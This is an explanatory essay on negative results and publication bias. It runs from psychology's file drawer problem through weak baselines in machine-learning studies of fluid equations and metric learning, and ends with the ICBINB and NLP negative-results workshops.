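# Negative results and the file drawer in machine learning and alignment research

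## What a negative result is and what the file drawer does

A negative result is a finding that a method does not do what its developers hoped. Usually the method does not beat a baseline, which is a simpler or older method used for comparison. Researchers in experimental fields get many such results and publish few of them. The file drawer is their name for the finished or abandoned studies that never became public.

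Both ideas come from older sciences, mainly psychology and statistics. They also apply to machine learning, which builds programs by fitting them to data, and to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. A group choosing its next project in these fields relies largely on what other groups report. If those reports leave out most failures, the group will overestimate some methods.

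### Sterling, Rosenthal and the drawer

Researchers have suspected since at least 1959 that journals print an unrepresentative sample of research. That year, T. D. Sterling published a paper on how decisions to publish affect the conclusions readers can draw from significance tests. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a result at least as large as the one observed, and by convention researchers call a result significant if the answer is under 5%. In *Publication Decisions Revisited* (1995), Sterling, Rosenbaum and Weinkam examined studies from 11 major journals and found that the bias towards significant results was still there.

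The name comes from Rosenthal's *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* (1979), which describes an extreme case. Suppose that none of the effects in some field are real. About one test in twenty will still come out significant by luck, which statisticians call a Type I error. If journals published only that 5% and the other 95% stayed in file drawers at the lab, readers would think the field was flourishing.

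Rosenthal did not claim that any real field looked like this. He wanted a way to bound the damage, and his answer became known as the fail-safe number. Convert each of *k* published results to a standard score *Z*, which averages zero when there is no effect. The combined score is the sum of the *Z*s divided by √*k*. Now add *X* studies from the drawer and assume that their scores average zero. The sum stays where it was and the divisor grows to √(*k* + *X*), so the combined score sinks. The fail-safe number is the *X* at which it reaches 1.645, the one-sided 5% threshold:

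*X* = (sum of *Z*)² / 2.706 − *k*

Ten published studies with a score of 2 each give a fail-safe number of about 138. Scargle objected in 2000, as the University of Texas' *The File Drawer Problem (Publication Bias)* relates, that this calculation ignores the bias in the file drawer. The drawer holds the studies left over after the significant results are published, so if there is no effect, their average score is below zero (about −0.11). Using that average in the same example lowers the fail-safe number to about 59. The fail-safe number therefore depends on a guess about studies nobody has seen, and a better measurement has to start from a complete list of the studies that people ran.

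### Two counts of what goes missing

Publication bias is the tendency for a study's outcome to affect whether it gets published. It is difficult to measure because unpublished studies are hard to find and may be worse than published ones. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, avoided both problems by using a list of studies run through Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation. Researchers propose survey experiments, reviewers pick the best proposals, and a professional survey firm runs them on a representative sample of American adults. TESS also requires samples large enough to detect a plausible effect, so every study on the list had passed a quality check before anyone knew its result.

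The archive held 249 studies from 2002 to 2012. Franco and colleagues searched for the resulting papers and wrote to the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they found none. They were able to establish what had happened to 221 of the studies and what those studies had found. They called a result strong if the tests supported all or most of the hypotheses and null if they supported few or none, relying on each study's own researchers to report which results were significant.

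| Result | No paper | Paper, but unpublished | Published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 31 | 7 | 10 | 48 |
| Mixed | 10 | 32 | 40 | 82 |
| Strong | 4 | 31 | 56 | 91 |

About 21% of the null results were published, compared with 62% of the strong ones. The most important column counts the studies that were never written up, which were about 65% of the null results and about 4% of the strong ones. Once a paper was written, the result made little difference to its chance of publication, with 10 of 17 null papers published and 56 of 87 strong ones.

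This evidence is too weak to clear editors of blame, because seventeen papers is a small number and the authors who wrote up a null result probably had the more publishable ones. Of 26 authors who explained in detail why they had written nothing, 15 assumed that a null result had no chance of publication, even where they found it interesting, and nine had moved on to other projects. The remaining two eventually published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

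When a failed study goes unpublished, a second group may unknowingly repeat it. Franco and colleagues point to the wasted effort, but they worry more that the second group will get a significant result by chance. The literature would then mislead readers, because it would contain one success and no failures.

TESS is probably a mild case, since people who have won a competitive grant for expensive data have good reason to publish something. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) estimated that across political science, a significant result is ten to a hundred times more likely to be published than a null one. In the TESS data the ratio is about three. Their estimate comes from a calibrated model, not a count, so it deserves less trust, though it is higher than the TESS ratio, as one would expect.

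Some evidence suggests that the habit can change. Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2025), in *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, followed TESS projects begun after those in the original study. Researchers still left null results in the file drawer, but substantially less often than a decade before. In an earlier working paper on the same survey, *Knowledge Production Processes* (2023), Moniz and colleagues also found that statistical significance did not influence publication once a researcher had submitted a manuscript.

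Another way to see the missing results is to look at studies whose outcome cannot affect publication. Pre-registration means recording the hypothesis and the planned analysis before the results are known. In a registered report, a journal's reviewers also judge the question and methods at that stage, and the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers do what they said they would.

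Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 registered reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 with 152 ordinary papers, which they drew from a search of 633 journals for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis". Of the ordinary papers, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports.

Some of that gap may arise because registered reports attract hypotheses that are less likely to be true, since a researcher who expects a null result has more to gain from guaranteed publication. Scheel and colleagues say only that less publication bias, fewer false positives, or both are a plausible factor. Still, it is hard to believe that 96% of the hypotheses psychologists test are supported. Pre-registration seems to have a smaller effect without the promise of publication. *Preregistration in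 practice*, a later comparison of psychology papers, cites two other studies in which the share of positive results was lower in pre-registered work than in other work, at 64% against 79% and 48% against 66%. Both pre-registered samples included some registered reports, so the effect of pre-registration alone may be even smaller.

### What counts as negative in machine learning

"Negative" has a fairly clear meaning in psychology because researchers start from a hypothesis. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter et al., 2024), an ICML paper that argues for publishing more failures, supplies a hypothesis for machine learning. What it calls the field's usual null hypothesis is that a proposed method does not perform significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. A result is positive if it rejects this hypothesis and negative if it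 fails to.

They then divide negative results into two kinds. In a novel-method negative result, a newly proposed method fails to beat existing ones. In an existing-method negative result, an established method turns out to perform worse than people believed.

Their best example of a negative result about an existing method is a 1994 paper by Bengio and colleagues on recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. Training passes an error signal back through all the steps, and each step multiplies the signal by some factor. If the factors are mostly below one, the signal shrinks towards zero, so the network hardly learns from anything far back in the sequence. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network, published in 1997, to get around this weakness.

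Negative results about novel methods are harder to find. The closest example Karl and colleagues give is a section in Redmon and Farhadi's 2018 report on an object detector, which describes modifications that did not help. The modifications were small, the section analyses them only briefly, and the detector itself worked. Karl and colleagues think that negative results about existing methods are better regarded in the field and published more often. This is probably because readers already care whether a famous method works, but need a reason to care that an unknown one failed.

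The definition is broad, and it helps to distinguish between the outcomes that people call negative. Suppose a new training method scores 71.2% and the baseline 71.0%, and rerunning either one with a different random seed moves its score by half a point. This experiment has found no detectable difference. The new method might be slightly better or worse, and a larger test could still show which. If the new method scores 65% under the same conditions, it has clearly lost to the baseline, and a reader may conclude that this version is worse on this test. Karl and colleagues' definition includes both cases, because neither allows anyone to reject the null hypothesis.

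A proof of impossibility is a different kind of negative result. The simplest neural network is a single unit that outputs 1 when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ exceeds a threshold *t*, and 0 otherwise. It cannot compute "exactly one of the two inputs is on". For the output to be 0 when both inputs are off, *t* must be at least zero. For it to be 1 when either input is on alone, *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each exceed *t*, so their sum exceeds 2*t*, which is at least *t*. The unit therefore also outputs 1 when both inputs are on, which is wrong, and no amount of data or tuning can fix this. But the proof holds only under its assumptions, and a network with one more layer can compute this function.

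### Why a failed run may show very little

An experiment may fail because of a mistake in the code. Karl and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal, adding that the experimenters may have chosen bad hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that are fixed before training) or tried the method on the wrong problem. They answer that positive results have the same weakness, since a tiny improvement may depend on one lucky setting or a convenient choice of dataset. They cite Varoquaux and Cheplygina's analysis of contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, which found that in several cases the winner's margin was smaller than the noise in the evaluation.

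This is a fair answer, but positive and negative results are not quite symmetrical. Karl and colleagues observe that people associate implementation errors more with negative results. Bugs usually lower a score, and programmers tend to keep looking for them while the score is bad and stop when it is good. A single success also shows that the method can work, whereas a single failure shows only that one configuration did not work, and there may be thousands of others.

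Teytelman (2018), in *Reevaluating the Quest for Negative Results*, argues that pushing scientists to write up tentative failures would do harm, because some of them are not failures. Teytelman co-founded protocols.io, an open online repository for research methods, and worked with biologists who were trying to get DNA into single-celled marine organisms. Over a year, a biologist might try a hundred slightly different procedures and find one that works. The biologist tests that one repeatedly with proper controls, but has tried each of the others only once and does not know whether they would work for someone else or in a closely related species. Testing every failure to the standard of a publishable finding would take so long that the biologist might never find the procedure that works.

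### Where machine learning differs

A machine-learning project is often more like that year of trial and error than like a TESS experiment. Changing a loss function and retraining a small model may take an afternoon, so a researcher can run dozens of variants before choosing one for the paper. This is less true at the largest scale, where a single training run is very expensive. In a 2016 post on the statistics blog Data Colada, Simonsohn distinguishes the file drawer (studies that researchers do not report) from p-hacking (analyses within a study that they do not report). When one project includes forty variants, it is hard to say which of these has happened. Either way, the reader sees the best score but does not know how many variants were tried.

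Formal hypothesis tests are also uncommon. The "usual null hypothesis" is mostly a reconstruction of what authors have in mind when they show in a table that their score is higher than the baseline's. This makes the file drawer harder to measure. Scheel and colleagues could check what happened to the first hypothesis in a paper, but someone counting failures in machine learning often has to decide what the authors were claiming before checking whether it held. Pre-registration would help, but Karl and colleagues report that it has not caught on, despite a workshop on it at NeurIPS, another of the field's main conferences. They attribute this partly to the pace of the work and researchers' need for flexibility.

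Machine-learning researchers post preprints without waiting for a journal, and alignment researchers also write on public forums, where they can report a failed experiment without an editor's approval. This would leave the file drawer nearly empty if editors were the main obstacle, but the TESS researchers mostly stopped before any editor saw a paper. Free space online has not helped much in biology either. Teytelman set up an online group for the marine-biology project, and the funder explicitly encouraged members to share what had not worked. After two years they had posted 150 methods, fewer than five of which reported negative results, though they readily discussed their failures in meetings and in the discussion threads.

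## How often machine-learning papers report failure

Machine learning has no register of projects comparable to the TESS archive, so nobody can say what share of its failures end up in a paper. Researchers can count how many published papers report a failure, but few have done so. The most careful count covers only the use of neural networks to solve equations from fluid mechanics. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) and *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026), which discuss unreported failures, both take their machine-learning figures from that area.

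### Seventy-six claimed wins

A partial differential equation (PDE) describes how a quantity such as velocity or pressure changes across space and time. For decades, computational scientists have written programs that solve these equations approximately, and many groups have since trained neural networks to solve them faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) asked how many of the reported speed-ups came from a fair comparison.

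One survey tried to find every paper that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related partial differential equation and compared its speed with that of a standard method. A search of 258 researchers' Google Scholar profiles and the papers citing two key articles produced 358 candidates, of which 82 met the criteria when the search closed in April 2023. Of those 82 papers, 76 (93%) claimed that machine learning beat the standard method, four reported that it lost, and two reported similar or mixed results.

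McGreivy and Hakim called a baseline weak if the comparison broke either of two rules. First, the two methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver divides space into a grid, and a coarser grid gives a faster but less accurate answer. Researchers often generate their training data on a very fine grid and then time the network against that same run. The network's answers are less accurate than the solver's, which spends much of its running time on that extra accuracy. Second, the standard method must be efficient for the equation being solved, because a poor choice can be orders of magnitude slower than a good one.

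Of the 76 claimed wins, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful, and 14 looked fair. The 14 that looked fair tended to report smaller improvements. McGreivy and Hakim gave papers the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure. They also emailed every paper's authors and changed six verdicts after reading the 15 replies, though six of the replies expressed disagreement with them.

The 79% is the share of comparisons that were unfair, not the share of methods that failed. Some of those networks might still beat a fair baseline, but the only way to find out is to rerun the comparisons with one.

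### From a thousandfold to sevenfold

The most cited paper in the review introduced the Fourier Neural Operator, a network that its developers described as up to 1,000 times faster than traditional solvers. In one test, a simulation of a fluid moving in two dimensions, the network took 0.005 seconds and the standard solver took 2.2 seconds, 440 times as long. But the solver used a 256 × 256 grid, and the developers reduced its output to 64 × 64 before giving it to the network.

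McGreivy and Hakim repeated the comparison with a discontinuous Galerkin solver, which describes the flow inside each grid cell by a small polynomial. A grid of 7 × 7 cells was enough to match the network's accuracy. With eight coefficients per cell, the solver tracked 392 coefficients, compared with 65,536 points on the original grid. The network was only seven times faster than this solver. Some of the remaining advantage may come from the hardware, because the network ran on a graphics processor and the solver ran on a laptop's ordinary processor.

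In other cases the network turned out to be slower. DeepONet, another network that learns to solve whole families of equations, had been 24 times faster than a solver that took 0.009 seconds on a simple problem in which a flow carries a quantity along. A discontinuous Galerkin solver with 13 cells reached similar accuracy in 0.00006 seconds, which is 150 times faster than the original solver and about six times faster than DeepONet.

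| Method | Problem | Original comparison | Stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier Neural Operator | 2D fluid flow | Up to 1,000× faster | 7× faster |
| DeepONet | 1D advection | 24× faster | 10× slower |
| Physics-informed DeepONet | 1D Burgers' equation | Up to 1,000× faster | 10× slower |
| Machine-learning-accelerated fluid solver | 2D fluid flow | Up to 80× faster | Slightly slower |

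McGreivy and Hakim re-ran comparisons from ten papers, and the standard solver outperformed the machine-learning method in seven. They mostly chose highly cited papers with simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so their result doesn't show that 70% of the other claims would also fail.

Researchers published these failures, and readers counted them as successes. A weak baseline can therefore keep a negative result out of the literature even if nobody withholds a paper.

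Choosing datasets selectively has the same effect. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a widely used collection of test data, includes a deliberately useless method for comparing two time series. The method discards the first quarter of each series and measures the distance between the remaining parts. It does worse than the ordinary distance on most of the archive, but the archive's curators picked twenty datasets on which it did better. If a paper showed only those twenty, the method would appear to beat the ordinary distance every time.

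### A flat line in metric learning

An older re-test in metric learning suggests that the problem extends beyond physics. Metric learning trains a network to place images of the same kind close together and images of different kinds far apart, which is useful for image search. Much of the research consists of new loss functions, the formulas used to measure the network's error during training. One of the oldest is the contrastive loss, from 2006. By 2019 many papers were reporting more than twice its accuracy.

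*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found several reasons to doubt the improvements reported in metric learning papers. In some papers, the new method used a better network than the methods it was compared with. One widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50, while the competing methods used the older GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 already found a correct match for 48.7% of images in a standard set of bird photographs, compared with 41.1% for GoogleNet. Most papers also had no separate validation data and reported the best test-set accuracy reached during training.

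Some of the low scores for the contrastive loss seem to come from a 2016 paper that trained on only a small share of the available pairs. It used half as many pairs as there were images in each batch, so a batch of 32 images, which contains 496 possible pairs, would supply only 16. Later researchers mostly copied these scores without running the method themselves.

Musgrave and colleagues then tested 13 loss functions, plus one combination of a loss with a method for choosing pairs, using the same network and tuning budget. For each, they ran 50 rounds of automated search on validation data, trained the best version ten times and averaged the results. On the bird photographs, the contrastive loss put a correct match first 68.1% of the time, compared with 67.7% for the best of the later methods. The best later methods had a small lead over the contrastive loss on the other two datasets, with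 85.5% against 81.8% on cars and 76.2% against 73.1% on products from an online shop. The results form a nearly flat line from 2006 to 2019 when plotted by year of publication.

Musgrave and colleagues found in 2020 that a small part of the progress in metric learning was real, but most of it disappeared when methods were tuned equally. This evidence is indirect because they did not count failures, and it may not describe metric learning today. It does show that an inflated comparison can spread through a literature without each author inventing it, because later authors reuse the weak baseline from the papers they cite.

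### Asking about the projects nobody published

Re-tests can only examine existing papers, so to learn about unpublished work, someone has to ask the researchers. Boulesteix and colleagues, who worked in medical statistics, tried this in a pilot study published in 2015. They chose a narrow question about random forests, which make predictions by combining many decision trees. They asked whether researchers could use a trained forest to find pairs of variables that interact, such as a genetic marker that matters only for patients on a particular drug. Conversations with colleagues had given them the impression that many people had tried this without publishing anything about it.

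The study combined a literature search with a questionnaire. The search found several papers claiming success and one whose main result was a failure. The questionnaire was emailed to 67 researchers who might have worked on the problem, and covered whether they had tried to develop such a method, how well it had worked, whether they had given up and whether they had told anyone. Twenty-eight replied, 24 of whom answered at least one question.

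Boulesteix and colleagues did not publish a tally of failed or abandoned projects from those replies, partly because the researchers had described their ideas in private. The pilot therefore gives no rate of missing failures, even for this one question. Fewer than half of the researchers replied, so a rate would have been hard to trust anyway. People with an unpublished failure may be more likely to answer, or less willing if they still hope to publish.

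The paper by Boulesteix and colleagues is mainly useful for showing why failures are hard to count. A researcher may stop after a few disappointing runs, and it is unclear whether those runs count as a study. An algorithm may detect interactions between yes-or-no variables but miss them between continuous ones, which is a success or a failure depending on what its author promised. Some ideas also never made much sense, and leaving them out of the literature does little harm. Boulesteix and colleagues therefore adopted a narrower definition of publication bias for this kind of research. Under their definition, bias exists when, among sound tests of sensible ideas, the successful ones are more likely to be published. Applying it requires judging the quality of work that nobody has written down.

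### Counts made in 2025 and 2026

Language models have made it much cheaper to classify papers in bulk. Briggs and colleagues used them to extract data from about 100,000 political science articles and found that, among those using statistical methods, fewer than 2% reported only null findings in their abstracts, while over 90% highlighted significant ones.

The closest equivalent in machine learning is a second, much smaller sample in McGreivy and Hakim's review. They read the abstracts of all 400 papers that cited one prominent article on simulating fluids with machine learning, and 232 of the abstracts reported an experimental result they could classify. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results. They did not count criticism of an older method as a negative result if the abstract then introduced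 a better one.

If those 232 abstracts were a random sample, finding none would still be consistent with a true share of up to about 1.3%. That is not clearly different from the share in political science, so the result does not show that machine learning is uniquely bad. The abstracts also all come from papers that cite one article, so they are not a random sample of the whole field.

Several recent projects cover entire conferences, but they count things other than reported failures. Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, searched the abstracts of accepted papers at six major conferences for the phrase "state-of-the-art" and its variants. In 2025 it appeared in 28% of abstracts at NeurIPS, 23% at ICML and 41% at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. Many of the other papers present a dataset or a theorem, and some claim to be the best in different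 words, so the absence of the phrase doesn't make a paper a failure.

In *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closer to counting reports of failure. They collected nearly 250,000 papers, including the main proceedings of ICLR and several language-processing conferences, and used a language model to find those that discuss the limitations of large language models. By early 2025 these made up more than 30% of all papers about such models. These papers often report negative results about existing methods in a loose sense, since they describe something a well-known model does badly. They provide very little evidence of how often newly proposed methods fail.

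Authors also disclose weaknesses when a conference requires it. *What Limits Us?* (2026) analysed the limitations sections of 16,067 papers from ACL and EMNLP, two large conferences on natural language processing that now require such a section. Only 95 papers accepted under the requirement, or 0.6%, lacked a dedicated section. But an author can meet the requirement by stating, for example, that the experiments covered only English, without mentioning versions of the method that did not work.

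Another large project, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), used language models to assess how well 56,800 papers from five conferences documented their work. It studied reproducibility and did not count failed methods either. No one appears to have published such a count for a whole machine-learning conference. It now looks feasible, although a language model that reads only abstracts would miss any failure reported in an appendix.

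### Could the authors have fixed the failures first?

Researchers can produce a literature full of successes without hiding anything. Suppose a new method loses to the baseline in March. The researchers fix a bug and change the learning rate, and by June the method wins, so they publish the June result. Leaving out the March result hides nothing important, because the failed version was a stage in building the working one. Rerunning an experiment is easy in much of machine learning, so this must happen often. It could in principle explain why 93% of the papers on fluid equations claim a win.

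If papers rarely report failure mainly because researchers fix failing methods before publishing, though, most of the published methods should hold up against a good baseline. Seven of the ten that McGreivy and Hakim re-ran did not, and most of the reported progress in metric learning also disappeared. Researchers had not fixed these methods before publication, or at least had not made them work as well as the papers claimed.

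The re-tests do not show that authors knew about a bad result and left it out. The best evidence for that is a comparison McGreivy and Hakim made with a different type of network. A physics-informed neural network learns to satisfy the equation directly, and it is well known to be much slower than a standard solver on problems of this kind, often taking hours or days where the solver takes at most a few minutes. McGreivy and Hakim collected 60 papers that used such networks on fluid equations. In all 60, the researchers had run a standard solver to check the network's accuracy, so they must have noticed how long each method took.

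Of the 60 papers whose networks were slow, only seven compared the speeds anywhere, five of them in the abstract. Of the 76 papers claiming a win, 61 put the comparison in the abstract. Fixes made before publication cannot explain why so few of the first group reported the comparison, because their networks were still slow at publication.

The contrast is somewhat unfair. McGreivy and Hakim included papers in the group of 76 only if they compared speeds somewhere, but did not require this of the group of 60. Some authors may also have seen no need to repeat what every specialist knew. Still, seven out of 60 is very low for a method whose main practical weakness is its speed. Three other papers in the review are harder to excuse because they compared their method with a strong baseline in the body and a weaker one in the abstract.

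This is good evidence that authors leave unfavourable results out of the papers they publish, but much weaker evidence about papers that were never written. McGreivy and Hakim also suspect publication bias, because only four of their 82 papers reported that the method lost the comparison, and some of the successful methods did worse when other groups tested them. They say that this is evidence, not proof. Most failed machine-learning projects probably do go unpublished, given what the TESS researchers did with their null results, but for now the only support for this is analogy and what researchers say about their own work.

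Uneven debugging can also produce a weak baseline. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) lists developers' greater ability to fix bugs in their own method among the reasons that new methods look better than they are. A team that spends a month debugging its own method and an afternoon on the baseline has made an unfair comparison, even if every fix was legitimate.

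*A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* reports on a detector for faked videos that has extra components for analysing the frequencies in an image. The detector at first seemed to do worse than its comparison model, but this deficit went away when the researchers changed the training recipe. Reporting the first result would have wrongly attributed a training problem to the design. When the researchers trained the models with and without the extra components in the same way, they could detect no benefit from the components. If they had improved the recipe only for their own detector, they might have reported that it beat the comparison model.

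## The workshops for negative results

Since 2020, two workshops have welcomed papers on methods that still lose in a fair comparison. A workshop is a small meeting, usually a day long, held alongside a large conference. It has its own organisers and reviewers and usually accepts a larger share of submissions than the conference does. I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB) covers machine learning in general and has met at NeurIPS and ICLR. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP covers natural language processing.

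### From beautiful ideas to language models

Jessica Forde, Francisco Ruiz, Melanie Fernandez Pradier, Aaron Schein, Finale Doshi-Velez, Isabel Valera, David Blei and Hanna Wallach organised the first ICBINB, which met online during NeurIPS in December 2020. Their announcement, *I Can't Believe It's Not Better!*, describes an experience they expected every researcher to recognise. Someone has an elegant idea that the literature supports, implements it, checks the code and the derivations, and finds that it still doesn't work. They limited the first edition to probabilistic machine learning, which builds models from explicit assumptions about how chance produces data. Researchers in this field state the assumptions, fit the model and check it in separate steps, which makes the source of a failure easier to find.

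The first ICBINB call for papers had two tracks, which correspond roughly to the two kinds of negative result that Karl and colleagues later defined. One was for unexpected failures of new approaches, and the other was for problems with practices that people take for granted, such as a questionable metric or an old baseline. In the first track, the organisers preferred papers that explained the failure, but they did not require an explanation if the authors could show why the result mattered to other researchers. They also expected authors to present rigorous results and critique their own method.

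PMLR, a series that publishes machine-learning proceedings, has volumes for the 2020, 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2025 editions. They contain 61 papers in total.

| Edition | Theme | Papers in the proceedings |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Theory and practice in probabilistic machine learning | 16 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | "Beautiful" ideas that should have worked | 14 |
| NeurIPS 2022 | Falsifying hypotheses about deep learning | 7 |
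| NeurIPS 2023 | Failures of foundation models | 10 |
| ICLR 2025 | Failures of deep learning in real-world use | 14 |
| ICLR 2026 | Where large language models need to improve | 36 presented; no volume yet |

These numbers understate how many papers the workshop accepted. In 2020 the organisers accepted 34 posters, but only papers that reviewers nominated for their rigour were eligible for the proceedings. In 2025 they received 43 submissions and accepted 70%, or about 30. ICLR's page for the 2026 edition lists 36 papers. The workshop is therefore about as large as when it started, though this may be due to the size of the room and the number of reviewers rather than the number of negative results available to submit.

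The numbers also include papers that don't report failures. The 2021 volume includes an essay on aesthetic criteria in AI, and one of the 2023 papers is titled *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*.

The themes moved from new ideas towards the limits of well-known systems. In 2021 the organisers wanted beautiful ideas that had not beaten the state of the art, and gave neural networks as an example of an idea that at first lost to its baselines. By 2023 they were asking about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and described the series as ["slow science"](#) that resisted chasing leaderboard positions.

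The 2023 call also invited work on when such models would disrupt existing fields. The 2025 edition was about why deep learning disappoints in practice, in areas such as healthcare and robotics.

The rules on explanation became stricter too. Under the 2026 ICBINB call, a full paper of up to four pages must state a problem, a solution proposed in earlier literature, and the disappointing outcome. It must also include an investigation of why the solution failed and "ideally an answer". A "tiny paper" of up to two pages need only describe a challenge and a negative outcome.

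Investigating a failure makes it more informative, because the investigation can rule out a bug or a bad setting. It also takes more work, and Teytelman's biologist with a hundred half-tested procedures would have little to submit. The requirement that the solution come from earlier literature also suits failed replications better than failed new methods. The same call invites promising new attempts that fell short, but the template accommodates them less well than the 2020 track did. That is a loss if negative results about new methods are the least often published.

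### Negative results in language processing

The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP also began in 2020 and has run every year since. The seventh is scheduled for late October 2026 in Budapest, alongside EMNLP, and its organisers include Anna Rogers of ITU Copenhagen and João Sedoc of New York University.

The programme of the first edition lists 23 papers, in sessions on topics such as question answering and dialogue, and in one on "lessons learned the hard way". The result is clear from some titles, such as *NMF Ensembles? Not for Text Summarization!* and *Layout-Aware Text Representations Harm Clustering Documents by Type*. The day ended with a panel on the frustrations of leaderboards and of trying to get published systems to work.

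Byron Wallace of Northeastern University gave a talk there about his own failed projects. One concerned active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples that people label next. Wallace's group wanted to know whether examples chosen with one model would also be useful for training a different one. They found that active learning gave modest and inconsistent benefits even for the model that had chosen the examples, so the original question no longer made much sense. In another project, they devised what they thought was a clever way to generate extra training data. It seemed to help, but random changes to the data worked just as well. Without that random baseline, they could have published the method as a success.

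By 2026 the organisers had added problems of the language-model era. Their call for the seventh workshop lists 13 kinds of contribution, including unforeseen consequences in systems that act on their own, test data that leaked into a model's training set, and problems with using a language model as a judge. Most of the 13 concern established work, such as components that contribute less than their developers reported, results that depend on the random starting weights, or trivial baselines that do suspiciously well. An author may also report that a reasonable idea failed, preferably with a hypothesis about why, or submit preliminary results from an unusual approach.

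The one new feature of the 2026 call is an invitation for authors with accepted papers to nominate the specific work that reported the original positive result. The organisers hope to hold joint discussions of the two. If the original researchers take part, they could point out a setting that the later group got wrong, which is the usual doubt about a failed replication. An author whose own new idea failed has no earlier success to nominate, so this feature also favours negative results about existing methods.

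Submissions are at most four pages long. If another venue has rejected a paper, its authors can send the old reviews and their response to them. The new reviewers don't see these, but the organisers can take the revisions into account.

### Three papers from 2022

The 2022 ICBINB workshop asked for papers that stated a hypothesis about deep learning and then tried to falsify it. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, by Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), tried to falsify a popular explanation of why some networks generalise, or perform well on data they have not seen.

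Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss on the training data. Different training runs end at different minima, and the loss rises more steeply around some minima than around others. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its largest eigenvalue, λ, measures the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. A small step of length ε in that direction raises the loss by about

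½ λ ε²

A step of 0.1 adds about 0.5 to the loss if λ is 100, but only 0.05 if λ is 10. The loss on new data has its minimum at slightly different weights, so if a network is at a flat minimum, its loss should increase less when it moves from the training data to new data. This reasoning led researchers to develop sharpness-aware minimisation, a training algorithm that looks for flat minima.

If a low λ explained generalisation, changes that lower λ should help, and changes that help should lower λ. Kaur and colleagues found exceptions to both:

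- Larger learning rates lowered λ at every batch size (the number of examples behind each update), but with large batches the improvement in generalisation sometimes disappeared.
- Sharpness-aware minimisation also lowered λ at every batch size, and its benefits also disappeared with larger batches.
- Raising the batch size and learning rate together changed λ without affecting generalisation.
- Very high rates of dropout, which switches off random units during training, lowered λ while making generalisation worse.
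- Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, improved generalisation without consistently lowering λ.

These results count against λ as a general explanation, but not against large learning rates or sharpness-aware minimisation, which still helped when the batches were small. Another measure of flatness might predict generalisation better than λ.

*Lempel-Ziv Networks*, by Saul and colleagues (2022), reports the failure of a new method. Lempel-Ziv compression builds a dictionary of the fragments in a file. Two files with many fragments in common are probably similar, and researchers had used this to classify malware in sequences of up to 200 million steps, far longer than recurrent networks handle well. But the technique works only on discrete symbols, such as bytes. Saul and colleagues built a neural-network version that could take continuous data. It worked as a proof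 of concept, but it did not meaningfully improve on a standard long short-term memory network across various datasets and tasks.

They also warned about poorly tuned baselines in newer research areas, and with a worse baseline they might well have reported a positive result. This is a much fuller example of a negative result for a new method than the short section on failed modifications that Karl and colleagues cited.

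*When Does Re-initialization Work?* (Zaidi and colleagues, 2022) examined when resetting a network's weights during training improves generalisation. Earlier work had found that it did, yet few people used it. Zaidi and colleagues trained more than 15,000 image classifiers and found that resetting helped consistently when they used no other regularisation (techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training data). When they added other carefully tuned regularisation, resetting brought little or no further benefit, although the results became less sensitive to the choice of learning rate. When some of the training labels were wrong, resetting helped significantly even alongside the other techniques.

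A reader who remembered only that re-initialisation "doesn't work" would be mistaken. Finding where the benefit stopped also took thousands of training runs, more than most researchers will do for an idea they have already given up on.

### A record, and little evidence of influence

The workshops have produced a citable record. A researcher can find Saul and colleagues' paper, cite it and avoid building the same network. But sixty-one papers over five editions is a small record, and it does not show how many similar failures remain unpublished.

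It is harder to tell whether anyone uses these papers. The calls and proceedings contain no figures on later citations. Citation counts would also miss part of the benefit, because a researcher who reads about a failure and drops a similar plan usually publishes nothing that cites it. Surveying researchers about whether a workshop paper had changed what they worked on would be a better measure.

There is little sign that the workshops have changed how the field publishes. In 2026 the NLP organisers still described a near-universal focus on benchmark improvements, and the ICBINB organisers made a similar complaint in 2025. Both groups have a reason to stress the problem, since it justifies holding another workshop. Publishing practice might also have been worse without the workshops, and nobody has a comparison that could settle this. NeurIPS has a negative-results category in 2026, six years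 after the first ICBINB, but the timing doesn't show that the workshop caused it.

A separate venue could do some harm by marking negative results as second-rate work that doesn't belong in the main conference. In 2025 ICBINB accepted 70% of its submissions, while the main ICLR conference accepted 32%, so a hiring committee has reason to value the workshop paper less.

In their 2022 announcement, the organisers suggested that negative results may teach researchers far more than the incremental improvements in conventional papers. In 2026, ICBINB reviewers could nominate papers for an "Entropic Award", for the most surprising negative result, and a "Didactic Award", for the best explained.

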